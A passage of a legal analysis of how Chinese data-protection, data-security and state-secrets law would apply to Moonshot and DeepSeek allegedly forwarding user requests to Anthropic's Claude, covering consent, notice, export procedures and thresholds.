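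The material is personal information because the user was following a particular individual, even if the request gave no name. It is probably also sensitive, since a series of sightings shows where the person went. Facial recognition data would add biometric information. Recognisable passers-by have the same rights as the target.

Whether the footage is important data depends on how much it reveals about the sites. One picture of the street outside a barracks shows what any pedestrian can see, but hundreds of timestamped camera positions could show which approaches the cameras cover and when people and vehicles come and go. The standard's factor on security at key sites seems to describe this kind of material. For car companies, Beijing's export list, *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, treats street images and traffic counts around military zones, defence-industry units and government offices as important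 data. Kimi is not a car company, but the comparison is close because a picture of a military gate reveals the same things whether it comes from a car or a fixed camera.

The footage would be core data if leaking it could seriously harm national security, for example by exposing how a sensitive installation is protected. Only someone who knows the sites could judge whether the harm would be that serious.

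The surveillance itself may be more secret than anything in the pictures. The State Secrets Law allows the authorities to classify matters concerning defence, the protection of national security and criminal investigations. If the person was the target of a counter-intelligence inquiry, their identity and the fact of the surveillance could be state secrets, even though the cameras are in public view. An investigator would want to know whether the archive was classified and who owned it, which Anthropic's assessment that the user was "likely" affiliated with the PLA does not establish. If the archive belonged to the PLA, the military's own data rules would apply, but if a PLA user had borrowed it from the city police, civilian authorities would have a larger role.

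### Code and credentials from large companies

The engineer who used Kimi to build a system for a state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and live credentials from several large Chinese companies, including well-known technology firms. Little of this is likely to be personal information, apart from login names that identify particular employees.

Most of the source code may also be general data, since a leak usually harms mainly the company that owns it. The grade rises with the importance of the system. Code for booking meeting rooms would stay in the general grade, but the configuration of a system that controls part of a power grid could receive a higher one because it could help somebody attack that system, which is one of the standard's factors. Source code can also qualify for a higher grade if it concerns products under Chinese export control. It would also have to comply with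 the export-control rules, whatever its grade under the DSL.

A password is harder to grade because its importance depends on the system it opens. In its section on medical devices, Beijing's list classes account passwords as important data if they are for major systems and platforms on which the industry's development depends. An investigator would therefore have to trace each credential in the Kimi requests to its system. The grade depends on the harm a leak could have caused, even if the owner changed the password before anyone misused it.

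The DSL protects even general data to some extent. Article 29 requires data handlers to act immediately on a security incident, notify users promptly and report to the authorities as the rules provide. Once Moonshot knew that customers' working passwords had passed through a relay service to an American company, it had a strong reason to warn those customers. Anthropic made the issue public on 10 September, so Moonshot would find it difficult to claim ignorance after that date.

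State ownership does not make a company's information a state secret. State-owned enterprises have ordinary commercial secrets, and some also have classified contracts. The information's legal status would depend on how the particular project was classified.

### Internal plans for an AI programme

A technology company's employee gave DeepSeek documents that, according to Anthropic, contained the full specifications, organisational structure and strategic objectives of a flagship AI programme. The names in an organisation chart are personal information, though normally not sensitive. The rest is primarily a trade secret. Chinese law protects trade secrets separately, and they are not one of the DSL's data grades.

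Regulators have moved towards treating technical material from AI development as important data. Livingston and Nunlist describe a draft standard, which the industry ministry issued in May 2024, that listed AI algorithms, control programs, source code and training data. Beijing's list includes the source code of AI algorithms, key components, foundation-model data and test data. The regulatory news service MLex reports that guidelines for industrial sectors, including software, cover core designs and source code. All three concern the technology itself, so specifications detailed enough to help a competitor rebuild a system might qualify. A statement of strategy, however, would have to fit one of the vaguer factors, such as the trade secrets of key companies that affect industrial competitiveness.

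Beijing's entry on AI is also narrow, covering exports of training data in the form of text, speech or images but not video. DeepSeek's live forwarding of a document to get an answer would hardly fit. A saved conversation that a company later sent to Claude to produce training examples comes much closer, so the list could cover a document when it is sent again for that purpose, even if it didn't cover the original forwarding. The list is a bigger concern for Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, than for DeepSeek, whose home province, Zhejiang, has its own list. Zhejiang's list covers business-to-business e-commerce and clearing and settlement, according to DLA Piper.

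The plans could contain state secrets if the programme belonged to the government or the armed forces, or if the company was working on a classified research project. "Flagship" could mean the company's most prominent product or a national project, and Anthropic does not say which.

### A police system built around ID numbers

In the other Chinese example from DeepSeek, engineers were building a case-management system for a municipal Public Security Bureau, the city's police. They wrote a tool that uses national ID numbers to compare a person's movements with police records. Anthropic does not say whether their requests contained real records. Developers often send only code and invented test entries, but they may paste in real records to find out why a program fails.

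If the engineers sent only code, they exposed no citizen's personal information, although the code could show how the police connect their databases. Real records would be sensitive personal information. The PIPL lists a person's movements as sensitive but doesn't mention ID numbers, which Beijing's list counts as sensitive in the car industry. Article 36 of the PIPL requires state authorities to store inside China the personal information they handle, and to carry out a security assessment if they really need to provide it abroad. Article 36 sets no minimum number of people, so a single real police record would be enough to raise an issue under it.

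The industrial guidelines that MLex describes count sensitive personal information on more than 100,000 people as important data. A city's police register would easily exceed that threshold, but the few rows an engineer needs to fix a fault would not. Moonshot's almost 300,000 forwarded requests would exceed it only if about one in three introduced a new person's sensitive information, or if some requests contained long lists of people.

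Details of an open investigation may be state secrets. The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law also covers "work secrets", which is information held by an authority that is not a state secret but could cause some harm if leaked. Internal descriptions of police software could easily fall into this less sensitive category. An investigator would need the bureau's classification decisions as well as DeepSeek's logs.

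### Could the companies have known what users pasted?

Moonshot and DeepSeek have a reasonable defence that they could not have known which data was important. A chatbot provider does not choose what users send, and it receives more requests than any employee could read. Users would also object if somebody tried. Even a careful reader could not tell whether a password was for a canteen's booking page or a power station, or whether a street in Chengdu led to a military site. The users and their employers had this knowledge. Article 2 of the 2024 provisions strengthens the defence if the authorities had told neither company that such data was important.

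The argument against the companies starts with their decision to forward requests abroad. A provider that keeps requests on its own servers in China can leave them unchecked without exporting anything, but a company that forwards them unchecked has decided to export whatever they contain. It should have expected names, code and business documents among hundreds of thousands of requests, even if it could not say which requests contained them.

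DeepSeek's position is worse if it did select users of coding tools, who often send code and passwords. Selecting them would mean the company was already inspecting requests automatically and could have added a filter for sensitive material. A simple program can recognise a Chinese ID number with few false alarms, because the last of its 18 characters is a check digit calculated from the others. Many API keys also follow a recognisable pattern. Both companies have even less excuse for the saved conversations, since they had time to remove sensitive material before sending them to Claude.

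A filter would not have caught everything, so the companies' responsibility should depend on the type of data. They have a weak claim to ignorance about personal information, because a general chatbot is certain to receive some. Their claim is much stronger for an isolated file of important data, particularly if no authority had published the category. But under the standard, companies should also consider the effect of combining data from many sources. Thousands of code samples and internal documents from Chinese companies, all held by one American competitor, may together reveal more about Chinese industry than any of them does alone. Moonshot and DeepSeek were better placed than any single user to see that risk.

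### What important data, core data and state secrets require

A person can consent to the export of their own personal information, subject to the other export rules. Their consent does not permit the export of important data, because the law protects the public's interest in that data. Under Article 31 of the DSL, the Cybersecurity Law governs the export of important data that operators of critical information infrastructure collect or produce in China, while the CAC and other ministries set the rules for other companies. In either case, the exporter must first pass the CAC's security assessment and, according to DLA Piper, get its industry regulator's approval.

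A company that handles important data also has continuing duties within China. Under Articles 27 and 30 of the DSL, it must appoint people responsible for data security, assess its risks periodically and report the results to the authorities. DLA Piper also lists annual audits and computer systems that meet the third level of China's cybersecurity protection scheme. These duties fit a business that regularly holds such data better than a chatbot provider that receives one sensitive file by chance, so a regulator would have a stronger case if it could show that such files arrived regularly.

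Article 21 requires stricter management of core data but does not set out a separate export procedure. The authorities seem very unlikely to approve the transfer of core data to an American AI company through an anonymous reseller. The heavier fines for breaching the core-data rules therefore matter more in practice than any export procedure.

Article 36 of the DSL probably does not apply. It forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without approval, and Anthropic is a private company. Even if Anthropic later shared some of what it found with American authorities, DeepSeek and Moonshot would not have given those authorities the data themselves.

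The State Secrets Law prohibits sending secrets over the internet or other public networks without the required protection, and sending them abroad without official approval. Users cannot waive these prohibitions by accepting terms of service. Even if Moonshot had told the Chengdu user that an American model would answer, and the user had clicked "agree", exporting any state secrets in the footage would still have been illegal.

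The State Secrets Law also requires network operators to stop transmitting posts that appear to leak secrets, keep records, and report the posts. This duty covers information that users publish, so it is hard to apply to a private chatbot request. The law's general prohibitions and the operator's duty to cooperate with investigators are more useful to the authorities.

### Where the user may also be at fault

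If the Chengdu footage was secret, the user probably broke the law by uploading it to Kimi, because a public chatbot is not a protected channel for state secrets. This would have been true even if Moonshot had answered with its own model on a server in Beijing. The forwarding also disclosed the footage abroad, which the user had not chosen and may have had no way to discover.

Article 40 of the DSL forbids contractors that build government systems or process government data from keeping, using, disclosing or passing on that data without authorisation. If the engineers on the police system pasted real police records into DeepSeek without the bureau's permission, they breached this duty before DeepSeek forwarded anything. They could have got similar help without sending the records to an outside company by running one of DeepSeek's published models on the bureau's own network. The bureau may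 share the blame, because the same article requires it to approve such contracts strictly and supervise the contractor. If the requests contained only generic code with invented records, the engineers may have done nothing wrong.

For the two corporate users, much also depends on what they had permission to do. An employer that supplied the DeepSeek account and encouraged staff to use it for internal documents can hardly accuse an employee of leaking them to DeepSeek. An employee who ignored a ban on outside tools may have broken a confidentiality agreement. The engineer who used Kimi had credentials from several companies, and each owner could have set different conditions. Article 27 of the DSL requires organisations to train their staff in data security, so an employer with no rules on chatbots may also have failed to meet that duty.

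Users who uploaded police records or military footage without permission are still not the exporters, but their fault may affect the investigation because it gives them good reason not to complain. The CAC may have to identify them from the companies' logs, and some users could become suspects as well as witnesses.

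## Were users told, and did they agree?

A user who described an illness to Kimi may have agreed to let Moonshot process that information without agreeing to let Moonshot send it to an American competitor. Under the PIPL, these are separate decisions. The law also requires a company to explain what it will do with personal information before doing it, so forwarding requests in secret can be unlawful even if the company did not need consent.

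### The duties in order

Under Article 13 of the PIPL, a company may handle personal information only on certain grounds. One is the individual's consent. A company may also handle information when this is necessary for a contract with the individual, staff management, a statutory duty or an emergency. Within reasonable limits, it may handle information for news reporting or information that is already public. Only laws and administrative regulations can add other grounds.

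The list has no equivalent of "legitimate interests", a flexible basis that many companies rely on in Europe. DeepSeek (2026) cites legitimate interests in the European supplement to its privacy policy as one basis for using people's data to train and improve its models, but it could not justify that use to the CAC on the same basis.

Article 17 requires the company to tell people clearly and truthfully, before it handles their information, who it is and how to contact it, why and how it will handle the information, what kinds of information it will use, how long it will keep them, and how people can exercise their rights. If any of this changes, the company must tell them again. Under Article 14, it also needs fresh consent if it relied on consent and has changed the purpose, the method or the kinds of information. A customer who signed up for Kimi before any forwarding began would therefore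 have been entitled to a new notice when the forwarding started.

Under Article 23, a company that passes personal information to another handler must name the recipient and obtain the individual's separate consent. These requirements do not apply when the recipient is an entrusted party, which only follows the company's instructions, so Moonshot might describe Anthropic as a supplier of computing. But Anthropic had accepted no instructions from Moonshot, and a relay service that kept conversations in order to sell them would not be an entrusted party either.

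Article 29 requires separate consent to handle sensitive personal information, and Article 30 also requires an explanation of why the handling is necessary and how it affects the person. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian must consent. These rules are difficult for chatbot companies, and DeepSeek tries to avoid the problem by telling users in its policy not to enter sensitive information. This may reduce the amount DeepSeek receives, but a user who enters it anyway has not consented to its export by doing so.

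Article 39 governs exports. It applies whether the foreign recipient is a handler or an entrusted party, so Moonshot would gain little from calling Anthropic a supplier. English versions differ on the kind of consent it requires. CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law, has "specific consent", while Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information* has "separate consent", the more usual translation. (Prighter is also the firm that represents DeepSeek on privacy matters in the EU.) Both versions give the same contents for the notice:

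- the foreign recipient's name
- its contact information
- the purpose of the processing
- the method of processing
- the kinds of personal information involved
- how the individual can exercise their PIPL rights against the recipient

A company could put all the information these articles require on one screen, but a user's acceptance of its general terms would not count as separate consent.

### What a lawful notice would have said

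The PIPL does not prescribe any wording. If Moonshot wanted to forward a Kimi request through a relay in Singapore, a notice like the following would have covered the points in Articles 17, 23, 30 and 39.

> We would like another company's AI model to answer this request. If you agree, we will send your question, the earlier messages in this conversation and any attached files to [relay operator, address, telephone, email] in Singapore. The relay operator will pass them to Anthropic PBC [address, privacy contact] in the United States, whose model, Claude, will write the answer.
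>
> Both companies will receive any personal information in this material. It may include names, contact details and sensitive information, such as health records or a person's movements. We need to send it because [reason]. A leak abroad could affect you or others by [likely effects]. The relay operator will keep the material for [period] and Anthropic for [period].
>
> To see, correct or delete what either company holds about you, contact it at the address above and quote [reference]. We will use Claude's answer to train our own models only if you tick the separate box below.
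>
> If you refuse, Kimi's own model will answer and we will not send your request abroad.
>
> [Send to Anthropic] [Answer with Kimi]

Moonshot could have filled in some of the blanks easily, but in the paragraph on users' rights it would have been promising a right that users could not exercise. The relay hid users' identities, so if someone in Chengdu had written in to ask for a request to be deleted, Anthropic could not have told which request was theirs.

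An honest notice would also have revealed to customers that Kimi was not answering them, and helped Anthropic find the forwarding. It would probably have ended the forwarding within days. It is therefore unlikely that either company ever showed users a notice that met Article 39, although this isn't proof.

### What the companies told their users

In its *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), Moonshot AI says that it stores personal information in China and "will not provide any of your personal information outside China" unless it obtains separate consent and complies with Chinese law. If Moonshot forwarded personal information without that consent while making this promise, it told users something false, which is worse than leaving something out. Article 5 of the PIPL forbids companies to handle personal information by misleading people.

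This version of the policy took effect on 4 August 2026, just after the months for which Anthropic gives a total. The CAC would have to check whether the version in force when Moonshot allegedly forwarded the requests contained the same promise. Moonshot issues the policy in Chinese and English, and the Chinese text prevails if they conflict.

Moonshot's lawyers would point to other clauses in the policy, which allow the company to entrust work to technical service providers that must follow its instructions, and to share information with partners so that functions such as APIs work. But Article 39 requires the recipient's name, and these clauses give only types of recipient. Moonshot also links to a list of the third parties it shares information with. An investigator should check whether Anthropic or a relay service ever appeared on that list. An entry would help to show that users were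 told, but not that they separately agreed.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), also in force since 4 August, contain a broader clause, under which Kimi "may incorporate or interact with" third-party services, including APIs, and users are responsible for reviewing those services' terms. Claude could be described as such a service, but users can hardly review a company's terms when its involvement is secret. The clause also deals mainly with Moonshot's liability if an outside service fails. Under the terms, the privacy policy prevails if the two conflict, so Moonshot could not use this clause to escape its promise about exports.

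DeepSeek's policy is vaguer. The English version dated 10 February 2026, which was in force in July, allows DeepSeek to share personal information with service providers that help it "provide, support, and develop" its services. DeepSeek also says it will use "appropriate safeguards" for transfers out of certain countries where the law requires them. This wording could cover suppliers abroad, so DeepSeek would be harder to accuse of breaking an express promise, but it is still too general to satisfy Article 39. A user in China would presumably have accepted the Chinese version, and the CAC would look at that version first.

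The developers whose requests DeepSeek allegedly selected may have accepted different terms. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 29 April, apply to individuals and businesses that use its API, which is how coding tools usually connect. DeepSeek's privacy policy leaves application developers to tell their users what happens to their data, but developers who did not know about the forwarding could not have told users about it.

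Moonshot's foreign customers may have seen other wording too. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, writes in *Is Kimi AI Safe to Use in 2026?* that Moonshot's privacy policy allows it to share personal information with service providers and affiliates. This competitor's summary is weak evidence of the exact terms, but such permission would have the same defect as DeepSeek's.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists opaque privacy policies among the concerns that data protection authorities raised repeatedly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Christakis reports that in South Korea, DeepSeek acknowledged its failures, suspended its service, and blocked transfers to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, before resuming service within ten weeks. By 2026, DeepSeek could not plausibly claim that it had never considered whether users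 should know which companies receive their data.

The published documents do not rule out some other notice, such as a pop-up. Anthropic is more confident about what individual users knew than about what customers in general knew. It writes that the engineer at the state-owned enterprise "had no way of knowing" and that the technology company whose plans went through DeepSeek was "almost certainly" unaware. It gives no evidence for either statement, and its claim about the engineer is hard to reconcile with its admission that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

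The companies could answer the allegation with records, since on-screen consent normally leaves a copy of the text, the date it appeared and a log of who accepted it. Moonshot promises in its policy to announce major changes by text message, pop-up or other conspicuous means, so it had a way to reach its customers.

### Was forwarding necessary to perform the contract?

The companies' best defence is that they did not need consent, because Article 13 waives it when handling is necessary to conclude or perform a contract to which the individual is a party. A user who asks Kimi a question has a contract with Moonshot, which must provide an answer. Moonshot could argue that it performs the contract by getting the answer elsewhere if its servers are full or its own model would answer badly, as a courier company may hand a parcel to another carrier. The August terms help this argument a little,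 because they describe the services only as "powered by large language models" without specifying whose models.

The Guangzhou Internet Court considered a similar defence in what was reportedly the first Chinese judgment on sending personal information abroad. It decided the case on 8 September 2023 and published the decision in August 2024, according to Hunton's *The first case in China on personal information protection*.

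Mayer Brown's *Guangzhou Internet Court issues the first decision on cross-border transfer* (2024) describes the facts. A customer bought two membership cards from the Shanghai affiliate of a French hotel group and, in 2022, booked a hotel in Myanmar through the group. He then learned from its privacy policy that it shared customers' information with recipients in many parts of the world. He sued both companies, arguing that the booking required only his name, an ID number and one way to contact him, and that this information needed to go only to Myanmar. The companies replied that they needed the information for the booking and for a worldwide membership scheme, that the hotel industry worked this way, and that he had clicked "I agree" in any case.

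Morgan Lewis' *Chinese court concluded landmark case on cross border transfer of personal information* (2024) explains that the court first asked whether the contract made consent unnecessary, and found that it did for some transfers but not others. The court accepted that the group needed the customer's name, telephone number, email address, postal address, nationality and bank card number, and had to send information to the hotel in Myanmar and the central reservation system in France. But it found that the booking did not require the group to share his information with all its business partners and marketing staff, so the French company needed separate consent for that.

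The customer's click on "I agree" did not count as separate consent. The policy was 20,000 words long but did not make clear where the information would go, who would receive it or how foreign recipients would handle it. The court cited a national standard, GB/T 42574-2023, under which ticking a box to accept a whole policy does not necessarily count as separate consent for a particular use.

The court ordered the French company to apologise in writing and pay 20,000 yuan (about $2,800) for economic losses and some reasonable expenses, according to Mondaq's *Landmark China data ruling offers critical lessons for multinationals on cross-border transfers*. Both companies had to delete the customer's data, but the Shanghai affiliate was not liable for damages because it had taken no part in the unlawful transfers. The court also allowed the customer to sue without first asking the companies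 for access or deletion, because he was complaining about inadequate notice and consent. DeepSeek and Moonshot users could try to sue on the same grounds without making such a request first.

Paul, Weiss' *Chinese court releases landmark decision on requirements for cross border transfer* draws a general rule from the judgment that a company needs no consent for an export within the scope and purpose necessary for the contract, but needs separate consent for anything beyond that. Privacy World's *Court ruling in China on personal data transfer by international hotel chain* (2024) notes that Chinese judgments below the Supreme People's Court generally do not bind later courts. This judgment does not bind the CAC either, but its reasoning follows the text of Article 13 and is likely to carry some weight.

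Part of the judgment helps the AI companies. The customer had asked only for a room in Myanmar, but the court treated a computer system in France as necessary to the booking because hotel groups use such systems. DeepSeek could describe Claude as a similar background system, since most people do not expect to approve each server that handles their request.

The comparison fails because the customer chose the hotel in Myanmar, which needed his details to receive him, whereas a Kimi user chose only Kimi. Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026), updated on 20 July, lists one model and one algorithm "used in connection with Kimi", both Moonshot's own. Moonshot publishes the list partly to protect users' right to know. The notice is a record of official filings and may not name every supplier, but a customer who read it would reasonably have concluded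 that a Moonshot model would answer.

Customers are also buying answers from a particular model. Models differ in quality, price and the data people are willing to give them. A user linked to the Chinese military, or an engineer at a state-owned enterprise, might have chosen Kimi because it was Chinese. Such a user would not have accepted Claude, even if it gave a better answer.

The alleged facts also undermine the claim that forwarding requests to Claude was necessary. If DeepSeek forwarded only some of its tagged users' requests, its own models presumably answered the rest and could have answered the forwarded ones too. Moonshot could have used Kimi, made customers wait, or asked their permission. Claude may have been cheaper or better for a particular task, but that would make forwarding useful to the company rather than necessary. A relay that used false identities and stolen credentials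 would also be difficult to defend as normal industry practice.

The contract defence is even weaker for training. When Moonshot allegedly saved the forwarded exchanges to improve its own models, it was serving its own business, as the hotel group did when it shared data for marketing. Kimi's August terms license Moonshot to use customers' inputs and outputs for "model optimization", and its help page, *Data Usage and Sharing*, explains how to opt out. But the page allows such training only if the data is strictly de-identified, and neither document tells customers that Anthropic will receive their conversations. The defence does not cover the replayed conversations at all.

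The contract ground in Article 13 requires the individual to be a party to the contract, and some users may have had no contract with DeepSeek or Moonshot. An engineer whose employer bought API access, or a developer who reached DeepSeek through a routing service, may have dealt only with the employer or the routing service. The contract ground would not cover their personal information unless they had also accepted DeepSeek's terms.

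The defence would work for a service that openly offered a choice of models. If a customer selected Claude from a menu, the service would have to send the request to Anthropic to perform the contract, so the export would be necessary. Even then, Article 13 would remove only the need for consent. The company would still have to give the notice that Article 17 requires and, on the natural reading of Article 39, name the foreign recipient. DeepSeek and Moonshot could therefore win the argument about necessity and still have broken the law by not telling users. A separate exemption for contracts may spare a company the CAC's export procedures, but it does not remove the duty of notice.

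### People named in a prompt

The person the Chengdu cameras followed may never have used Kimi. The same is true of the employees named in the technology company's documents, and of any citizens whose police records the engineers pasted into DeepSeek. The PIPL gives all of them rights over their personal information. A user cannot give separate consent on their behalf, and the contract defence does not apply to them because they are not parties to the user's contract.

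Moonshot's terms require users to obtain informed consent from the people concerned, anonymise their information or leave it out. This may allow Moonshot to blame a user who ignored the rule, but it does not mean that those people consented. Even a user who asked a colleague for permission to put their CV into Kimi would have obtained consent only for Kimi. The user could not have asked about Anthropic without knowing that Moonshot would forward the Kimi request there.

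Article 72 of the PIPL exempts individuals who handle personal information for personal or family affairs, so a user who asks Kimi how to help a sick relative does not need to follow the law. The exemption does not cover Moonshot. Similarly, the police may handle citizens' records without consent when their statutory duties require it, but DeepSeek has no police duties and could not use that ground to send the records abroad.

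In some cases, a company could rely on the information already being public. A question about an actor's newspaper interview would probably qualify, if the company handled the information within reasonable limits. Surveillance footage, police records and internal organisation charts would not qualify.

Every chatbot company has some version of this problem, because users constantly mention their friends, colleagues and neighbours. A strict reading of Article 13 would make it difficult to run an ordinary chatbot even on servers in China, so the CAC is unlikely to build a case merely on Kimi having processed a stranger's name, though its generative AI rules separately require companies to protect what users type. Forwarding goes beyond what an ordinary chatbot needs to do, because it gives the information to a foreign recipient that neither the user nor the person named knew anything about.

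Article 39 makes no exception for people who are hard to reach. Moonshot could not have asked permission from a passer-by it knew only as a face in a video, and DeepSeek could not have contacted someone it knew only by an ID number. Without another legal ground, the companies had to anonymise the material or keep it in China. Anonymising a letter that mentions a Ms Wang might be simple, but anonymising the Chengdu footage would have defeated the user's purpose, which was to have the AI judge one particular person's behaviour.

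## Which export procedure applied?

Even after telling its users about an export and obtaining their consent, a company may have to complete one of the CAC's three procedures before sending data abroad. The required procedure depends on the kind of data and the number of people it concerns, and small exports of ordinary personal information require none. DeepSeek and Moonshot may therefore have broken the export rules by skipping a procedure, or they may not have needed one. The published figures are not enough to determine which is true, but they show what other facts are needed.

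### The impact assessment

Article 55 of the PIPL requires a company to assess the impact on people before it exports any amount of personal information. The company must also do this before handling sensitive personal information or passing personal information to another party, so forwarding a medical question through a relay service would require an assessment on three grounds. The company carries out the assessment itself and needs nobody's approval for it. Under Article 56, it must consider whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the handling affects people's rights and security, and whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk.

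The CAC expects more detail for exports. Arnold & Porter's *China Clarifies Requirements on Personal Information Protection Certification* (2025) lists six matters that a company must assess before it applies for certification, and notes that a standard contract requires a similar assessment. The six matters include the foreign recipient's commitments and its ability to keep them, the risk of leaks and misuse abroad, how people can enforce their rights, and the effect of the recipient country's laws.

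Moonshot would have struggled to write a favourable assessment of the alleged forwarding. Anthropic had given Moonshot no undertakings, the relay operators worked under false identities, and some relays sold copies of the conversations. Article 55 does not forbid an export after an unfavourable assessment, but a company that recorded these risks and exported the data anyway would have documented its own fault.

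### Security assessment

The CAC's 2022 measures set out the steps of a security assessment. In DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), an English translation, they run as follows:

1. The company assesses the risks of the export itself, including the risks to national security and the public interest.
2. It submits an application, its risk report and the contract it intends to sign with the foreign recipient to the CAC's provincial office, which has five working days to check that the papers are complete.
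3. The national CAC has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application.
4. The CAC reviews the export together with State Council departments, provincial offices and specialist bodies. It has 45 working days, which it may extend if the case is complicated or the papers need correcting.
5. The CAC gives the company its decision in writing. The company has 15 working days to ask for reconsideration, and the second decision is final.

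Without an extension, the official steps take up to 57 working days. Anthropic's count of Moonshot's traffic begins in early May 2026. If Moonshot had applied then, it might have waited until late July for an answer.

The reviewers consider whether the export is necessary, whether the recipient's protection meets Chinese legal standards, and how the laws and cybersecurity of the recipient's country affect the data. The contract with the recipient must state where the data will be kept and for how long, limit any further transfer, and set out what happens if the data leaks. An applicant that knowingly submits false documents fails the assessment and may face legal liability.

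The CAC's March 2024 provisions extended the validity of an approval from two years to three. The company can apply for another three years. According to National Law Review's *China Releases Updated Guidance on the Application for Security Assessment* (2025), the purpose, scope and recipients must stay the same, and the number of people may grow by no more than 20 percent over the number approved for the first three years. A fast-growing chatbot could easily exceed that limit. The company must also apply again before the approval expires if the purpose of the export, the recipient's use of the data or other circumstances change in a way that affects security.

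### Standard contract

The CAC published its standard contract in February 2023, and the measures governing it took effect that June. The company first carries out its impact assessment, then signs the CAC's text with the foreign recipient. The two may add terms that do not conflict with that text. The company may start exporting once the contract takes effect. It must file the contract and the assessment with the CAC's provincial office within ten working days of that date. The office checks the papers but does not inspect the company's premises.

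Of the three procedures, only this one lets data lawfully leave China before an outside body has reviewed the export. In return, the foreign recipient takes on duties that people in China can enforce against it, and agrees to answer the Chinese regulator's questions and cooperate with its inspections.

The filing remains valid for as long as the contract does. A company that regularly sends data to the same recipient can file once, using a reasonable estimate of the yearly total, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025), which summarises answers the CAC published in October 2025. If the recipient will pass the information to somebody else abroad, the company must disclose this in an appendix to the contract. After a substantial change, such as a new purpose, recipient or server location, the company must submit a revised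 filing with all the documents.

### Certification

The PIPL has provided for certification since it took effect, but the CAC and the market regulator issued full measures for it only in October 2025. These came into force on 1 January 2026. A company must inform people, obtain their separate consent and complete an impact assessment before applying to an accredited certification body.

According to Arnold & Porter, one of the main certification bodies asks applicants for data-flow diagrams, a description of the departments responsible, and a list of the computer systems involved. The body then draws up a plan for the case, tests the company's systems, visits its premises, and continues to supervise it after issuing the certificate. Each body sets its own time limits. A certificate lasts three years, and the company must apply to renew it six months before it expires.

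A certificate can cover regular exports to several recipients, so it is convenient for multinational groups that would otherwise sign a contract with each recipient. The company still needs a binding agreement with its recipients. Arnold & Porter found it unclear how that agreement should differ from the CAC's standard contract.

### The thresholds

The March 2024 provisions set the current thresholds and override the earlier measures where they conflict. The table applies to companies that do not operate critical information infrastructure. Companies that the authorities have designated as operators of such infrastructure need a security assessment to export any personal information, unless an exemption applies. There is no public sign that either DeepSeek or Moonshot has been designated.

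| What the company has sent abroad since 1 January | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Any amount of important data | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive personal information on at least 100,000 but fewer than 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
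| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Neither personal information nor important data | None |

The Chinese text of the provisions puts exactly 100,000 people in the middle band and exactly 1 million in the top one. English versions differ on these boundaries. Hao translates the middle band as "not more than 1 million" people, and on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, the assessment requirement applies to "over 1 million". The thresholds are numbers of people, not files or messages, so a thousand forwarded requests about one person add one to the total.

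Many guides still list thresholds that the 2024 provisions replaced. Under the 2022 measures, any company that handled the personal information of over 1 million people needed an assessment before exporting any of it, so a popular chatbot would have needed one before forwarding a single request that contained a name. The 2024 provisions removed this rule, raised the limit for non-sensitive information from 100,000 people to 1 million, and started the count on 1 January of the current year instead of the previous year.

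These numbers have not changed since. Article 5 of the new certification measures, in a translation by GMT8 Press, uses the same range of 100,000 to 1 million people, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still gives 100,000 as the limit of the exemption. A simplified regime for small businesses leaves the export rules largely unchanged, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) reports the CAC's clarification that a company using a contract or certification must apply for a security assessment once its total since 1 January passes the upper limit. The assessment covers all the personal information the company has exported under the earlier procedure. A company cannot avoid this by splitting its exports into smaller batches. For Moonshot, ten relay services with 100,000 people's information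 each would still add up to 1 million people, if the people were all different.

Free-trade zones may offer a way around the thresholds. A company registered in a zone may export data without any of the three procedures if the data is not on the zone's list. Moonshot is based in Beijing, so its lawyers could argue that ordinary chatbot questions are not on Beijing's list. But Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）* (2026) requires companies to apply to use the list, and district and then city officials review each application. Moonshot would therefore have had to describe its exports to those officials.

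### How many people sent 300,000 requests?

Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded Moonshot requests in ten days. Suppose first that every request contained personal information only about the user. If each user sent two requests, Moonshot exported the information of about 150,000 people and needed a standard contract or certification. If each sent ten, it exported the information of about 30,000 people and needed neither, provided nothing in the requests was sensitive. The result changes at three requests per user, which is well within ordinary use.

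The ten days are only a sample, and the count under the law starts on 1 January. If Moonshot had forwarded requests at the same rate for 100 days, the total would have reached about 3 million. Nobody has published an actual total for the year.

| Forwarded requests | Requests per person | People | Procedure if nothing was sensitive | Share of people with sensitive information that would require an assessment |
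|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 2 | 150,000 | Contract or certification | 1 in 15 |
| 300,000 | 10 | 30,000 | None | 1 in 3 |
| 3 million | 2 | 1.5 million | Security assessment | Already required |
| 3 million | 10 | 300,000 | Contract or certification | 1 in 30 |
| 3 million | 100 | 30,000 | None | 1 in 3 |

The last row assumes that the same customers kept returning. If the 30,000 people who sent ten requests each in the first ten days continued at that rate, they would have sent 3 million requests after 100 days, but they would still be only 30,000 people. Beijing's export list also counts each person only once. A tenfold rise in requests could therefore move Moonshot into the strictest category or make no difference, depending on how many of its users were new. Moonshot's account records could show how many were new, but Anthropic's could not, because relay accounts mixed different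 people's requests together.

Sensitive information has no exempt amount, so a single sensitive request matters more than any of these estimates. If only one request in a thousand contained sensitive information, such as an illness, a bank account or a child's details, the ten-day sample would hold about 300 such requests. It is hard to believe that hundreds of thousands of messages to a chatbot contained none. Moonshot therefore probably needed at least a standard contract or certification, even if there were few users.

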